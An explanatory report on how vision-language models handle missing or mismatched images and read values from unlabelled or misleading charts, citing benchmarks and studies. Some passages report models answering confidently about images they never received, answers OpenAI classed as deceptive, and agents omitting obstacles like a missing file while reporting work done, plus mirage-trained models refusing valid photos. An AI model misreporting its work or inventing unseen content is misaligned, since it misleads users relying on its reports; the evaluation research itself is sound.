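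A visual benchmark score means little unless it is reported with the same model's score without images. On MicroVQA with images, Gemini 3 Pro scores only 7 points higher than GPT-5.1, but the images added 37 points to Gemini 3 Pro's score and 18 to GPT-5.1's. This gain can understate how much a model uses the images, because the model may use an image to answer a question that it could also have guessed correctly without one.

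All the models in the table did better with images, so these results don't show that models ignore the images they receive, and Asadi and colleagues don't claim that they do. A model that invents a licence plate when given no photo may still read the plate correctly in a real one.

### Why OpenAI measured 9%

In August 2025, seven months before the Stanford study, OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reported a similar test. It used CharXiv, a benchmark of questions about charts from scientific papers, with all the charts removed. OpenAI classed 87% of the answers from its older model o3 as deceptive, compared with 9% of those from gpt-5-thinking, the reasoning version of GPT-5.

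OpenAI trained gpt-5-thinking on tasks it could not complete, including questions about images that were not available, and rewarded it for admitting that it couldn't. On these tasks, the reward reversed the usual incentive to guess.

The Stanford team tested GPT-5 too, and several differences in method could explain why its results look much worse than OpenAI's. The Stanford team also ran GPT models with reasoning switched off. OpenAI's questions were all about charts and resembled cases from the training, whereas the Stanford questions ranged from skin lesions to paintings. OpenAI counted replies as "deceptive" if they misrepresented the model's reasoning or actions, while the Stanford team counted any reply that showed no doubt. Neither team ran the other's questions, so nobody knows how much each difference matters.

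Later tests suggest that the problem did not end with GPT-5. Miah, Haque and colleagues (2026), in *Detect Before You Leap*, asked 14 models questions with the right picture, a black picture, or an unrelated one. GPT-5.4 answered about 97% of the questions with a black or unrelated picture without any sign of doubt, and Claude Opus 4.8 about 76%. (The published rates, 72.6% and 57.3%, are shares of all requests, a quarter of which had the right picture.)

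These rates are probably too high, because the grader checked only whether a reply expressed doubt. If a model received a photo of a dog instead of an X-ray and said so, that answer could count as a mirage. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (Ahmed, Miah and colleagues, 2026) compared this kind of grader with one that also had a description of the picture. Ten open models had mirage rates of 70 to 98% with the first grader and 45 to 88% with the second. People who checked a sample of replies found that even the second grader flagged too many.

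Changing the prompt helped the stronger models considerably. Miah and colleagues required each model to label the picture as related, unrelated or blank, as well as answer the question. GPT-5.4 then wrongly labelled 24% of the black and unrelated pictures as related, and Claude Opus 4.8 did so for 15%. Several weaker models still labelled most of them as related.

### What the training leaves out

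Ahmed and colleagues trace mirages to the way developers train these models. They compare the best possible model that uses the picture with the best one that ignores it and answers from the question alone. The difference in their training loss, the penalty that training tries to minimise, is

$$L_{\text{ignores}} - L_{\text{uses}} = H(A \mid Q) - H(A \mid Q, V)$$

Here *H* is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. The first term is the uncertainty about the answer *A* given only the question *Q*, and the second is what remains once the picture *V* is known. Suppose the prescriptions in the training data are all clearly legible, and 99% give the dose in milligrams and the rest in micrograms. Ignoring every photo raises a model's average loss by only 0.08 bits per answer on the question "Which unit is the dose in?" If the dose is 10 mg in 60% of cases and 15 mg in the rest, ignoring the photos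 raises the loss by 0.97 bits on a question about the dose. Training therefore strongly favours reading the dose from the photo but barely favours reading the unit.

Even a model that always uses the picture it is given can produce mirages. The usual training data pair every question with its picture, so the loss doesn't depend on what the model would write without one.

An experiment by Ahmed and colleagues with Qwen2.5-VL-7B supports this explanation. Before further training, the model produced mirages for 45% of blank and wrong pictures. Training it only on matching pictures raised the rate to 96%. When the training also included blank pictures with a refusal as the correct answer, the model declined every blank picture but still answered for 92% of the wrong ones. The overall rate fell to 6% only when the training also included wrong pictures. Teaching the model to refuse unanswerable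 questions about the right picture left the rate at 77%, so general practice in refusing isn't enough.

A two-stage version of this training reduced the rate in all ten open models tested, from 45–88% to 3–18%. But it also made the models refuse some valid pictures. Across four training runs of Qwen2.5-VL-7B that differed only in their random starting point, the model refused between 4% and 25% of them. At 25%, a pharmacist would have to read a quarter of the valid photos without the model's help.

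The trained Qwen model produced almost no mirages for blank pictures, but it still produced them for 24% of wrong pictures of the right kind, such as another patient's X-ray. A mix-up of prescription photos at a pharmacy would be even harder to detect, because "What dose does this prescription give?" fits any prescription. The model could detect the wrong photo only if the question also named the patient.

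### Missing files in newer models

OpenAI's more recent vision and deception tests do not update the 9% figure from 2025. The vision tests in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) cover only disallowed requests that combine text and images. Its tests for deception towards users used coding tasks and a broken search tool, not missing images.

The closest recent evidence comes from OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026), which reported that in two tests the new models failed more often than GPT-6 Astra to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. Extra instructions in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, substantially reduced these omissions. Leaving out an obstacle is different from inventing a picture, but it may mislead the user just as much. If the pharmacy asks an agent to enter 50 prescriptions, one photo is missing, and the agent reports only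 that the work is done, the pharmacy won't know about the missing photo.

### Comparing answers with and without the picture

The pharmacy's software should first check that each request contains an image file and that the image isn't blank. This needs no AI model and prevents the simplest failures. To find out whether the photos affect the answers, the pharmacy can ask the same question with and without the photo and compare the replies.

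Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues (2026), in *Mirage Probes*, use such a comparison to sort replies into three groups:

- If the reply without the picture says that the picture is missing or expresses uncertainty because of it, they treat the reply with the picture as grounded.
- If both replies give the same answer in similar words, they treat the reply with the picture as a likely mirage.
- If the model answers confidently both times but the replies differ, they call the case ambiguous, because the picture may have informed the second answer or merely triggered a different guess.

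The similarity of two replies is the cosine of the angle between their lists of word counts, and the threshold for a match is 0.7. "The dose is 10 mg" and "The dose is 15 mg" share four of their five words, so they score 0.8. That passes the threshold even though the doses differ, so the rule also requires the answers to agree.

If the pharmacy's model gives the same answer with and without a photo, that is weak evidence that it ignores the photo. Suppose the model always says "10 mg" without a photo, and 60 of 100 test prescriptions really are for 10 mg. A model that reads every photo perfectly would also say "10 mg" for those 60. But if the model still says "10 mg" for the other 40, the photos aren't influencing its answers as they should. The pharmacy should therefore test with photos whose correct dose differs from the answer the model gives without one.

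Both requests should be identical apart from the photo, including any line about attachments, and the request without the photo should not mention that it is missing. When Asadi and colleagues told GPT-5.1 that the images had been removed and asked it to guess, its accuracy fell on all three benchmarks they tried. A test that tells the model the photo is missing may therefore not show how it behaves when an upload fails unnoticed. Trying several wordings is also worthwhile. Ben-Levi and colleagues rephrased each question four times without changing its meaning, and for some questions this moved the reply from one group to another.

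Ben-Levi and colleagues also trained probes on the internal vectors of two open models to tell likely mirages from grounded replies when a picture was present. On VQA-RAD, a simple probe on the larger model classified single replies correctly 72% of the time. Probes that compared the two replies in a matched pair reached 96%, but software in daily use has only one reply to judge. The labels came from the three-group rule, so the probes can't confirm that the rule identifies real mirages. The researchers hypothesize that some mirages involve an internal representation of a false image, while others come directly from patterns in the text.

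Comparing replies can also work as a live safeguard. Asadi and colleagues report that a companion study checked heart-imaging models against altered questions and missing images, which reduced the combined system's mirage rate to zero without losing diagnostic accuracy. In the pharmacy, a live comparison would flag most correct readings of 10 mg along with the mirages, so it is more useful as a test before the system is used. The test can also include swapped photos. If the pharmacy replaces a 10 mg prescription with a 15 mg one and the answer stays at 10 mg, the model has failed, even if it describes the photo convincingly.

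## Reading values from charts that do not print them

A manufacturer receives a supplier's quality report as a PDF. It includes a bar chart of defective parts delivered per month, with blue bars for the supplier's Leeds factory and orange bars for its Turin factory. The supplier owes a refund for any month in which a factory delivered more than 66 defective parts. The manufacturer asks a vision-language model how many defective parts the Turin factory delivered in March.

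If a chart prints "70" on top of the orange March bar, reading the value is an OCR task, and the model only has to copy the right number. On an unlabelled chart, the model has to estimate the value from the height of the bar.

### Four steps and two formulas

The estimate takes four steps. The model must find the bars for March, use the legend to pick the orange one, read the scale from the numbers on the vertical axis, and work out which value the top of the bar corresponds to. The last step, interpolation, needs two labelled ticks on the axis. If their values are *v*<sub>1</sub> and *v*<sub>2</sub>, their heights in pixels are *y*<sub>1</sub> and *y*<sub>2</sub>, and the top of the bar is at height *y*, the bar's relative position between the ticks is

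$$f = \frac{y - y_1}{y_2 - y_1}$$

On a linear axis equal distances stand for equal differences, and on a logarithmic axis they stand for equal ratios. The value of the bar is therefore

$$v_{\text{linear}} = v_1 + f\,(v_2 - v_1) \qquad\qquad v_{\text{log}} = v_1 \left(\frac{v_2}{v_1}\right)^{f}$$

Suppose the axis is 300 pixels high and the bar reaches 210 pixels, so *f* is 0.7. If the axis runs from 0 to 100 on a linear scale, the value is 70. If it runs from 1 to 1,000 on a logarithmic scale, the value is 1,000<sup>0.7</sup>, or about 126.

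Suppose the model places the top of the bar 14 pixels too low, which is the height of one patch in Gemma 3. On the linear axis, the answer drops from 70 to 65.3, and the manufacturer doesn't claim its refund. On the logarithmic axis, the same error divides the answer by about 1.4, so 126 becomes 91.

Benchmarks usually accept an answer within 5% or 2% of the true value. For the Turin bar, a 5% tolerance allows an error of about 10 pixels on the linear axis and 2 pixels on the logarithmic axis. A 2% tolerance allows about 4 pixels on the linear axis and less than one on the logarithmic axis. The formulas also hold for truncated and inverted axes, as long as the reader takes the values from the ticks.

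### Finding the bar and matching it to the legend

Crowded charts make the first step harder. In *Diagnosing Bottlenecks in Data Visualization Understanding by Vision-Language Models*, Tartaglini, Grant and colleagues (2025) gave three open models simple scatter plots with 1 to 16 coloured shapes. All three models always counted one shape correctly and never counted 16 correctly.

Barely visible marks also cause errors. According to *Making Multimodal LLMs Reliable Chart Data Extractors* (2026), models often misread a zero-height bar and the bars after it. If Turin had no defective parts in February, the model might give wrong figures for both February and March. In line charts, models tend to miss sudden changes and report a smoother trend, probably because of a prior bias toward smooth trends.

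The second step, matching a mark to its legend, is harder still when the legend gives the scale, as on a map where darker colours mean higher values. *EncQA* (Mukherjee and Ren, 2025) tested nine models on 2,250 questions about synthetic charts that encode data in six ways, including position, length, area and colour. When asked for a value, GPT-4o came within 5% on 54% of the questions where position showed the value and 38% where length did. Its score fell to 20% for the area of a shape and 16% for the darkness of a circle.

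Even these scores overstate the models' ability. The values in the charts cluster around 50, so a program that always answered "50" would be within 5% about 38% of the time. GPT-4o did no better than that on lengths and much worse on areas and colours. It could see the differences between the marks, since it picked out the darkest or lightest circle every time, but it couldn't turn a shade into a number. The larger models in the test weren't reliably better than the smaller ones, and reasoning step by step didn't help with most combinations of task and encoding.

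Other charts and maps have no legend and print each value beside its line. *TerraArt* (Kawakatsu, Ly and Takasu, 2026) tested whether models attach these values to the right line. For example, if a map shows a point A inside two contour rings, the inner at 900 metres and the outer at 890, the ground rises towards A. A model that swaps the two values would conclude that A lies in a hollow.

The researchers drew similar plots in two versions with identical lines and values. In the first version, the number nearest to A belonged to the inner ring. In the second, the nearest number belonged to the outer ring, though it still sat on its own line. They then asked whether A was higher or lower than most of its surroundings, so a random guess would be right half the time:

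| Model | Nearest number on inner ring | Nearest number on outer ring | Outer ring, magnified crop | Outer ring, whole image doubled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 99% | 59% | 99% | 84% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 99% | 75% | 93% | 89% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 96% | 48% | 81% | 63% |

Two of the researchers took a similar test without knowing the answers and got 107 of 108 right. The smaller GPT-6 Luna fell from 82% to 21%, far below chance, so it was using the nearest number rather than guessing. Most models made this mistake even on plots where they had transcribed both numbers correctly, so better OCR wouldn't solve the problem.

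A magnified crop solved the problem for GPT-6.1 Sol but not for the two Claude models. Sol still made errors when the researchers enlarged the whole image by the same factor, so the crop may have helped by removing distant lines rather than by showing more detail. None of 11 other remedies that required no training, including worked examples and a tool that returned the correct value, removed the problem in any open model. Fine-tuning on contour plots usually did, but the gain didn't carry over to figure types missing from the training data.

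All seven open models with a clear drop on the contour plots also did worse on scatter plots when another group's name was nearest to the point in question. Kawakatsu and colleagues also tested line charts with named lines, but excluded the results because the competing name was one of the answer options. It is therefore still unknown how often models mix up the lines on an ordinary business chart.

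### Reading the scale

Niu and colleagues tested two open models, Qwen2.5-VL-7B and InternVL3.5-8B, on 500 clean bar charts with made-up names. Both models gave the exact value of more than 97% of the bars. The researchers then changed one feature at a time. When they changed a bar's height, swapped two legend entries or swapped the labels under the bars, each model read both the original and the altered chart correctly about 95% of the time. When they changed the axis scale, the rate fell to 72% for Qwen and 85% for InternVL. If the top of an axis changes from 30 to 60, a bar of the same height represents twice the value, and a model that attends mainly to the bar will miss the change.

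They also used activation patching to trace how the models arrive at a correct reading, testing pairs of charts that differed in the height of one bar. Copying the vectors for the area around the bar's top restored 78% of Qwen's original preference for the right answer and 94% of InternVL's. Copying the vectors for the unchanged body of the bar restored only 33% for Qwen and 49% for InternVL.

The models use the legend earlier than the height or the scale. By the middle layers, part of the legend's contribution has moved to the vectors for the name in the question ("Turin" in the supplier's chart). In another test, the researchers took the bar's height from one chart and the scale from another and copied both into a third run. Both models then favoured the value implied by that height and scale, so they seem to combine the two rather than recall a typical value. The tracing covered only charts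 that both models had read correctly, though, so it doesn't explain why they fail when the scale changes.

*Making Multimodal LLMs Reliable Chart Data Extractors* reports that models also often miscount the digits when tick values exceed 100,000, which can make the answer wrong by a factor of ten. *Do you "see" what I "see"?* (2026) found that most models misread vertical-axis labels more often than horizontal ones, probably because the text is rotated. If the title of the supplier's vertical axis is "Defective parts (hundreds)" and the model misses "hundreds", it reports 70 instead of 7,000.

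### Estimating between the ticks

Models often report the nearest tick instead of a value between two ticks. *PlotGround* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 models on figures from biology papers. In one figure, the axis was labelled 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4, and a bar clearly extended past the last label, to 4.99. Eight models answered exactly 4, and only three answered 5.

The models also often misread logarithmic axes. They generally recognised the scale but struggled to convert a position into a value. One model answered 300 when the true value was about 253, which is 19% too high, although the two values would be less than 8 pixels apart on the 300-pixel axis from the earlier example.

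Some developers may even encourage models to choose the nearest tick. *Skill-Decoupled On-Policy Expert Distillation for Unified Vision-Language Models* (2026) includes instructions for the model to answer chart questions using the nearest labelled gridline or tick, and not to estimate between lines. This makes sense if the right answers lie on gridlines, but on the supplier's chart, which has a tick every 20 parts, a model following these instructions would read 70 as 60 or 80.

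A model can give the wrong position for a shape even when its vision encoder has captured the right one. Tartaglini and colleagues trained probes to predict each shape's coordinates from the internal vectors of their three models. In the vision encoder, the probes were right 100% of the time, even though the models often gave wrong coordinates. In the language part of LLaVA-OneVision, the probes' accuracy dropped sharply and never recovered. The researchers conclude that the errors arise in the handoff between the two parts. With damaged documents, by contrast, Hwang and colleagues traced errors to the vision encoder itself.

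However, the probes had an easy task, because every shape sat on a whole number between 1 and 8. One unit on a 300-pixel axis of that kind is about 37 pixels. The vision encoder clearly retains a shape's rough position, but this experiment can't show whether it retains that position to within the 4 pixels that separate a good estimate from a bad one.

After fine-tuning on 100,000 examples, the three models' accuracy rose from 54–67% to 78–86%. This is still below the nearly perfect scores one might have expected on very simple plots.

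### Scores with and without printed values

Another team built a benchmark called CRBench to measure estimation on its own. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Do MLLMs Really Understand the Charts?*, wrote 2,453 questions about charts that don't print their values. They generated most of the charts with code and took those for 352 questions from sources such as Statista and Our World in Data. An answer had to be within 2% of the true value. These are the results when models answered directly:

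| | Generated line charts | Generated bar charts | Generated area charts | Generated radar charts | Real bar charts | All questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 93.7% | 90.1% | 56.7% | 84.0% | 80.4% | 78.6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 86.4% | 84.1% | 28.1% | 26.9% | 63.4% | 66.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 71.2% | 70.1% | 32.9% | 11.5% | 53.6% | 55.3% |
| GPT-4o | 25.2% | 22.4% | 15.2% | 12.8% | 15.2% | 21.7% |

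CRBench uses the 2% limit because people's estimates consistently fell within it in a preliminary study. On the benchmark itself, however, people's answers fell outside the limit on more than a fifth of the questions, so 100% accuracy isn't a realistic target for anyone reading by eye.

The team argues that most models rely on recognising text rather than on visual reasoning. This describes GPT-4o better than Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which came close to human performance on line and bar charts without printed values. The wide gap on radar charts, where the axes point in several directions, suggests that Qwen's skill depends on familiar layouts.

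Asking for step-by-step reasoning made little difference to GPT-4o and Gemini, and it lowered Qwen's score to 60.7%. A model the team trained to reason about axes and positions reached 67.1%, less than a point above Qwen's direct answers.

Scores on two older test sets suggest how much printed values help. *In-Depth and In-Breadth* (Fan, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared models specialised in charts on ChartQA, where most charts print their values, and PlotQA, where they don't. TinyChart, a model with 3 billion parameters, scored 83.6% on ChartQA and 32.6% on PlotQA. The researchers' own model scored 83.2% and 35.2%. Part of this gap has other causes, because the two sets contain different charts and questions, and some models, such as ChartLlama, were not trained on PlotQA.

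Mukherjee and Ren went through the 1,250 human-written questions in ChartQA's test set and found that a reader could answer 81% of them from the text in the image, without judging the height of a bar or the position of a point. A high ChartQA score is therefore weak evidence that a model can read values from the supplier's chart.

### Changing the data behind a chart

A model might also answer correctly because it has seen the chart before. *Chartographer* (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) tested this by redrawing published charts with different data. It took 440 questions from ChartQA, from CharXiv (the benchmark that OpenAI used for its missing-image test) and from ChartMuseum, a set of charts from 184 real-world sources. For each question, a model wrote code that reproduced the chart. The researchers then changed the data to make ten new versions, and a program calculated the new answers.

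The average accuracy of nine commercial models fell from 91.6% on the original ChartQA charts to 88.6% on the changed ones, and rose slightly on CharXiv. On ChartMuseum it fell much further, from 56.7% to 44.7%, and GPT-5.4 dropped from 70.4% to 55.4%. The models averaged 57.1% on ChartMuseum charts that the researchers had redrawn with the original data, so the redrawing itself didn't cause the drop.

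Jiang and colleagues also found that when a commercial model had answered the original ChartMuseum question correctly, it gave the right new answer on the changed chart 58% of the time, a new but wrong answer 33% of the time, and the old answer, now wrong, 9% of the time. For example, on a chart of how long people pursue various activities over their lives, Claude Sonnet 4.6 correctly named watching television as the longest-lasting time waster. It gave the same answer for a changed version where this was no longer true, and its reasoning fitted the old chart better.

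Repeated answers like this one are consistent with memorisation, but a model can also repeat an answer because the new chart looks similar. The new but wrong answers (33%) probably include cases where the model got the original right by luck. Some changed charts were also harder, such as one where the peak of a line moved to a month with no axis label. The models did best on questions they could answer from printed text and worse on those that depended on reading the chart's marks.

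### What the newest scores measure

The models in several of these studies are now old, and scores on the established benchmarks have risen a great deal. But most of those benchmarks mix estimation with other skills:

| Benchmark | Best recent score | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| CharXiv | 94.6% (GPT-5.5) | Basic elements of a chart, and reasoning about it |
| ChartMuseum | above 80% (several models) | Printed text, visual comparison, or both |
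| PlotGround-1k | 87.5% within 5%, 73.8% within 2% (GPT-5.6 Sol) | Estimating single values that the chart doesn't print |
| Chartography | 71.6% (Gemini 4 Argon) | Estimation, professional conventions and calculations |

CharXiv has four questions about basic chart elements for every question that requires reasoning, according to the Stanford AIMS Lab. High scores may also partly reflect familiarity with the benchmark. Mercor, an AI data company, tested models on its own extended version of CharXiv. GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Qwen 3.8-Max all scored about 83% on that version, compared with 92 to 95% on the original. The gap could also arise because the new questions are harder.

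PlotGround-1k is the closest match for the supplier's chart. Its 1,119 questions concern figures from 1,066 papers with publicly released data, so the researchers could calculate the true values instead of reading them off the figures. They excluded charts that print the answer. Claude Opus 5 came within 5% of the true value on 77.1% of the questions, and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash did so on 47.0%. Under the 2% limit, every model's score fell by between 11 and 24 percentage points. Paying more didn't reliably help. GPT-5.6 Luna scored 83.8% at about a tenth of a cent per question, while Kimi K3 scored 62.5% at over 8 cents.

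These scores probably overstate how well the models read charts in general. The AI agent that wrote the questions chose the clearest marks and dropped a question if its own reading of the figure was far from the calculated value. But the models had to read whole figures, often with many panels, at no more than 1,600 pixels on the longer side. A single panel may have had only a few hundred of those pixels.

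Chartography, from the data company Surge AI, tests models on charts from professional work, such as survival curves, wind roses and engineering diagrams. Experts set an acceptable range for each answer based on how precisely the chart can be read, such as 100 to 101 cm for the median height of a four-year-old girl on a growth chart. The best model at launch, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 45%. By November 2026, the top scores on Surge AI's leaderboard included 71.6% for Gemini 4 Argon, 71.0% for GPT-6 Astra and 66.3% for Claude Opus 5.5.

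That is fast progress, and the newest models would probably beat the published PlotGround scores too. Chartography also tests specialist knowledge and multi-step calculations, so its scores don't show how much of the gain comes from better estimation. Surge AI describes cases where earlier models made a single misreading, such as reading a peak two gridlines too low, and then reasoned soundly from it. Such answers look convincing to anyone who doesn't check the chart.

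### Tables, crops and pixel measurements

A common remedy is to convert the chart into a table, then answer from the table. The model lists the value of every bar, and it or a second model does the arithmetic. This makes the source of an error easier to find. When Fan and colleagues had their model extract the data before answering, its score on ChartQA's human-written questions rose from 52.3% to 57.0%, while its score on the machine-generated questions stayed at about 88%. Most ChartQA charts print their values, however, so this gain may not carry over to unlabelled charts.

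A table doesn't help if its numbers are wrong. Two of the three models that Tartaglini and colleagues tested answered substantially better when given the correct coordinates, but when they had to list the coordinates themselves, their answers improved little or got worse. For questions about many points at once, such as whether two quantities are correlated, even the correct coordinates lowered accuracy. Models built specifically to convert charts into tables also make mistakes. In one example from *Assessing Y-Axis Influence* (2026), one such model, DePlot, misjudges the values because the axis starts below zero.

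Software can check a table read from a chart by drawing a new chart from the table and comparing it with the original. Jiang and colleagues used this method to prepare their charts. A model compared the two images, listed the differences and corrected its data and code, repeating this for up to five rounds. People reviewed the difficult cases. For the supplier's chart, a redrawn March bar visibly shorter than the original would reveal the error.

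A second remedy is to let the model crop the chart and measure it with code, which replaces the model's estimate of a position with an exact measurement. The code finds the pixel rows of two ticks and of the top of the bar, then applies the interpolation formula. If the tick for 0 is in row 400, the tick for 100 in row 100 and the top of the bar in row 190, then *f* is (190 − 400) / (100 − 400) = 0.7, and the value is 70. Measuring with code doesn't help if the code measures the wrong bar or the model misreads a tick.

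PlotGround tried this with Claude Sonnet 5 as an agent on 500 questions. The agent repeatedly cropped and enlarged the figures, and in most runs it measured pixel positions directly. It came within 5% on 90.0% of the questions, and the median error of its accepted answers was 0.39%. The same model had scored 74.4% from a single look in the main test, but the agent also had sharper images and the text of the paper, so the whole difference can't be attributed to measuring. Each question took the agent 139 seconds on average and cost 41 cents, about 65 times as much as a single look.

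When the agent received the authors' data tables instead of the figures, its accuracy rose to 97.4%, with a median error of 0.001% among the accepted answers. Each question took 51 seconds and cost 11 cents. When the agent had both, it used the tables for 492 of the 500 questions and opened an image for only 20.

Charts on web pages often contain their own data. In *Beyond Pixels*, Lu, Shin and colleagues (2026) let models inspect the specification behind an interactive chart, which holds the exact values, and operate the chart's controls. Models that could do both were the most accurate in the test, scoring 81% on yes-or-no style questions, where guessing would get about half right. A PDF like the supplier's usually has no such specification, so the manufacturer would have to ask for the spreadsheet.

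The spreadsheet may not match the chart. While checking their questions, the PlotGround team found eight figures that disagreed with the data their authors had released. In one, a bar ended at about 7.7, but the value in the data was 8.28. GPT-5.6 Sol's reading agreed with the figure in all eight cases, so comparing a model's reading with the data can help find such conflicts. If the supplier's spreadsheet gave 60 defective parts for March and its chart showed 70, the manufacturer would still need to find out which was right before claiming the refund.

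## Misleading and damaged charts

A chart can mislead even when every value in it is correct. Suppose a supplier's Leeds factory delivered 50 defective parts in April and its Turin factory delivered 52. If the chart's axis starts at 0, the two bars look almost the same. If it starts at 49, the Leeds bar is one unit high and the Turin bar is three, so Turin looks three times as bad even though it delivered only 4% more defective parts.

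The statistician Edward Tufte introduced a measure for this kind of distortion, the lie factor:

$$\text{lie factor} = \frac{\text{size of the effect in the graphic}}{\text{size of the effect in the data}}$$

Both effects are relative changes. From Leeds to Turin, the height of the bar grows by 200% and the number of defective parts by 4%, so the lie factor is 200 / 4 = 50. A faithful chart has a lie factor of 1. For two bars with values *v*<sub>1</sub> and *v*<sub>2</sub> on an axis that starts at *b*, the formula becomes

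$$\frac{(v_2 - v_1)/(v_1 - b)}{(v_2 - v_1)/v_1} = \frac{v_1}{v_1 - b}$$

The second value cancels out, so the distortion depends only on how close the axis starts to the first value. Starting at 40 would give a lie factor of 5, and starting at 25 would give 2. Before comparing bar heights, a careful reader checks the lowest number on the axis and looks for a break further up.

### Other ways to distort accurate data

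An inverted axis has its low values at the top, so a rise looks like a fall. *Navigating the Mirage* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a chart of gun deaths in Florida. Readers can catch this by checking whether the numbers on the axis increase upwards.

A dual-axis chart plots two lines on different scales. If the left axis runs from 0 to 100 and the right one from 0 to 1,000, then 70 on the left is at the same height as 700 on the right. The lines may cross or rise together only because of the chosen scales. The reader has to match each line to its axis and compare the numbers instead of the heights.

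Areas can exaggerate differences too. If a bubble's radius is proportional to the value, doubling the value quadruples the area. The area grows by 300% and the value by 100%, so the lie factor is 3. In a tilted 3D pie chart, the slices at the front look larger than equal slices at the back. The reader should rely on printed values, or check the legend to see whether radius or area represents the value.

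A supplier can also show only a favourable period, such as the six months in which defects fell. The lie factor may then be exactly 1, because the bars match the data shown. A careful reader checks the first and last dates and asks for the full series. Running an axis far beyond the data makes a real rise look flat, but this is easier to spot from the tick values.

### How much these designs change a model's answers

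In *The Perils of Chart Deception*, Mahbub, Islam and colleagues (2025) made 800 pairs of charts from ChartQA's data tables, with 100 pairs for each of eight misleading designs. Both charts in a pair showed the same data, but only one was misleading. Ten models used a seven-point scale to answer the same question about each chart, such as how large the difference between two bars was. Nothing in the prompts suggested that anything might be wrong.

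Inverted axes shifted the answers of all ten models by a statistically significant amount. Stretched or squashed charts did so for nine models, truncated axes for seven, and 3D pie charts for only three. Gemini 2.5 Pro detected the inversion in 79 of the 100 inverted charts, while none of the open models mentioned it. The study measured only whether answers shifted, so some shifts may have brought a wrong answer closer to the truth.

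A larger study from July 2026 fixed this. Mahbub, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Chart Deception in Vision–Language Models*, again used 800 pairs and ten models, but calculated the correct answer to each question from the data. Their Deception Score is the average increase in error caused by the misleading chart:

$$\text{Deception Score} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big(|M_i - G_i| - |O_i - G_i|\big)$$

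Here *G* is the correct option, *O* is the model's answer for the honest chart and *M* its answer for the misleading one. If the correct option is 3 and the model picks 4 for the honest chart and 6 for the misleading one, its error grows from 1 to 3, and the pair adds 2 to the sum. These are the scores for six of the models. The last column gives the result when the model first extracted the chart's data:

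| Model | All designs | Inverted axis | Truncated axis | All designs, data extracted first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.50 | 1.97 | 0.38 | 0.26 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.42 | 2.19 | 0.34 | 0.23 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.11 | 0.39 | 0.01 | 0.14 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.10 | 0.18 | −0.01 | 0.02 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.64 | 2.09 | 0.66 | 0.51 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 0.62 | 2.11 | 0.15 | 0.37 |

Inverted axes account for 57% of the extra error across all ten models. Mistaking a moderate increase for a moderate decrease is an error of four points, so a model that did this on half the charts would have an average error of about 2. Unsuitable chart types, such as a line connecting unrelated categories, had the next largest effect, adding 0.57 points on average. Truncated axes added 0.26. A truncated axis exaggerates a difference, but a model that reads the ticks can still get the values right.

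The two studies got different results for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Inverted axes, truncated axes and distorted aspect ratios all shifted its answers significantly in the 2025 study, but none of them did in the 2026 study. Such results probably depend a good deal on the exact charts and questions, so a model that did well in one study may still misread the next inverted chart it is given.

### People fall for misleading charts too

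Tonglet, Tuytelaars and colleagues (2025), in *Protecting multimodal large language models against misleading visualizations*, compared 19 models from 2023 and 2024 with earlier results for people on two tests, CALVI and CHARTOM:

| | Honest charts | Misleading charts |
|---|---|---|
| People, CALVI | 80% | 39% |
| Models, CALVI | 52% | 24% |
| People, CHARTOM | 89% | 49% |
| Models, CHARTOM | 48% | 22% |

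People and models both lost about half their accuracy, but they had trouble with different tricks. People got only 16% of the dual-axis questions right, while the models got about 36%. On distorted areas, people scored 92% and the models 7%, although the models' figure comes from just five questions. Someone who checks a model's answer by eye may therefore catch a misread bubble chart but miss a dual-axis error.

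Newer models do better, but on the full set of charts from Tonglet and colleagues, GPT-5 still scored 55.9% on misleading charts, compared with 89.5% on honest ones. Some correct answers also came from prior knowledge, which wouldn't help with a supplier's unpublished figures. On 22 questions about real events, GPT-4o scored 77% with the chart and 50% without it.

### Extracting the data before answering

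In the method behind the last column of the Deception Score table, the model first writes a structured description of the chart, including its values and the range and direction of its axes. It then answers using both this description and the image. The method removed 76% of the extra error for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 49% for GPT-4o and 41% for Qwen3-VL-32B. Two of the ten models, Gemini 2.5 Flash and the smallest Qwen model, did slightly worse with it. In some of Flash's failures, the description correctly recorded an inverted axis, but the model still answered from the visual impression.

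Even with the description, inverted axes added 1.35 points of error for GPT-4o. The prompt didn't mention deception, but its template included an optional field for "visual warnings", which may have worked as a hint.

Tonglet and colleagues used a model to extract a table from each chart, then had a text-only model answer questions from the table alone. This raised accuracy on misleading charts by 15 to 20 percentage points for three small open models. Giving the models both the table and the image brought no significant gain, because they kept relying on the image.

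One of these models, InternVL2.5-8B, extracted the table correctly from 81% of the charts with a truncated axis, 15% of those with an inverted axis and none of those with dual axes. The method lowered accuracy on honest charts for all three models. When GPT-5-mini extracted the tables, accuracy was 9 points lower on misleading charts and 20 points lower on honest ones than when GPT-5-mini answered from the image, probably partly because the text-only model that answered from the tables was weaker.

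A more elaborate system, ChartCynics, works better with strong models. It crops out the title, legend and axes and has a model inspect them for known tricks. This model isn't given the question, so an expected answer can't bias its inspection. A separate program extracts the text and numbers, and a final step weighs the two reports against each other.

Zhang and colleagues tested ChartCynics on 305 questions from the *Unmasking Deceptive Visuals* (2025) benchmark, which covers 21 tricks. With ChartCynics, Gemini 3.1 Pro's accuracy rose from 70.5% to 81.3%, and the share of answers that were wrong because of the trick halved to 9.5%. On 110 deceptive charts from earlier studies, its accuracy rose from 68.2% to 86.4%.

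### Warnings and false alarms

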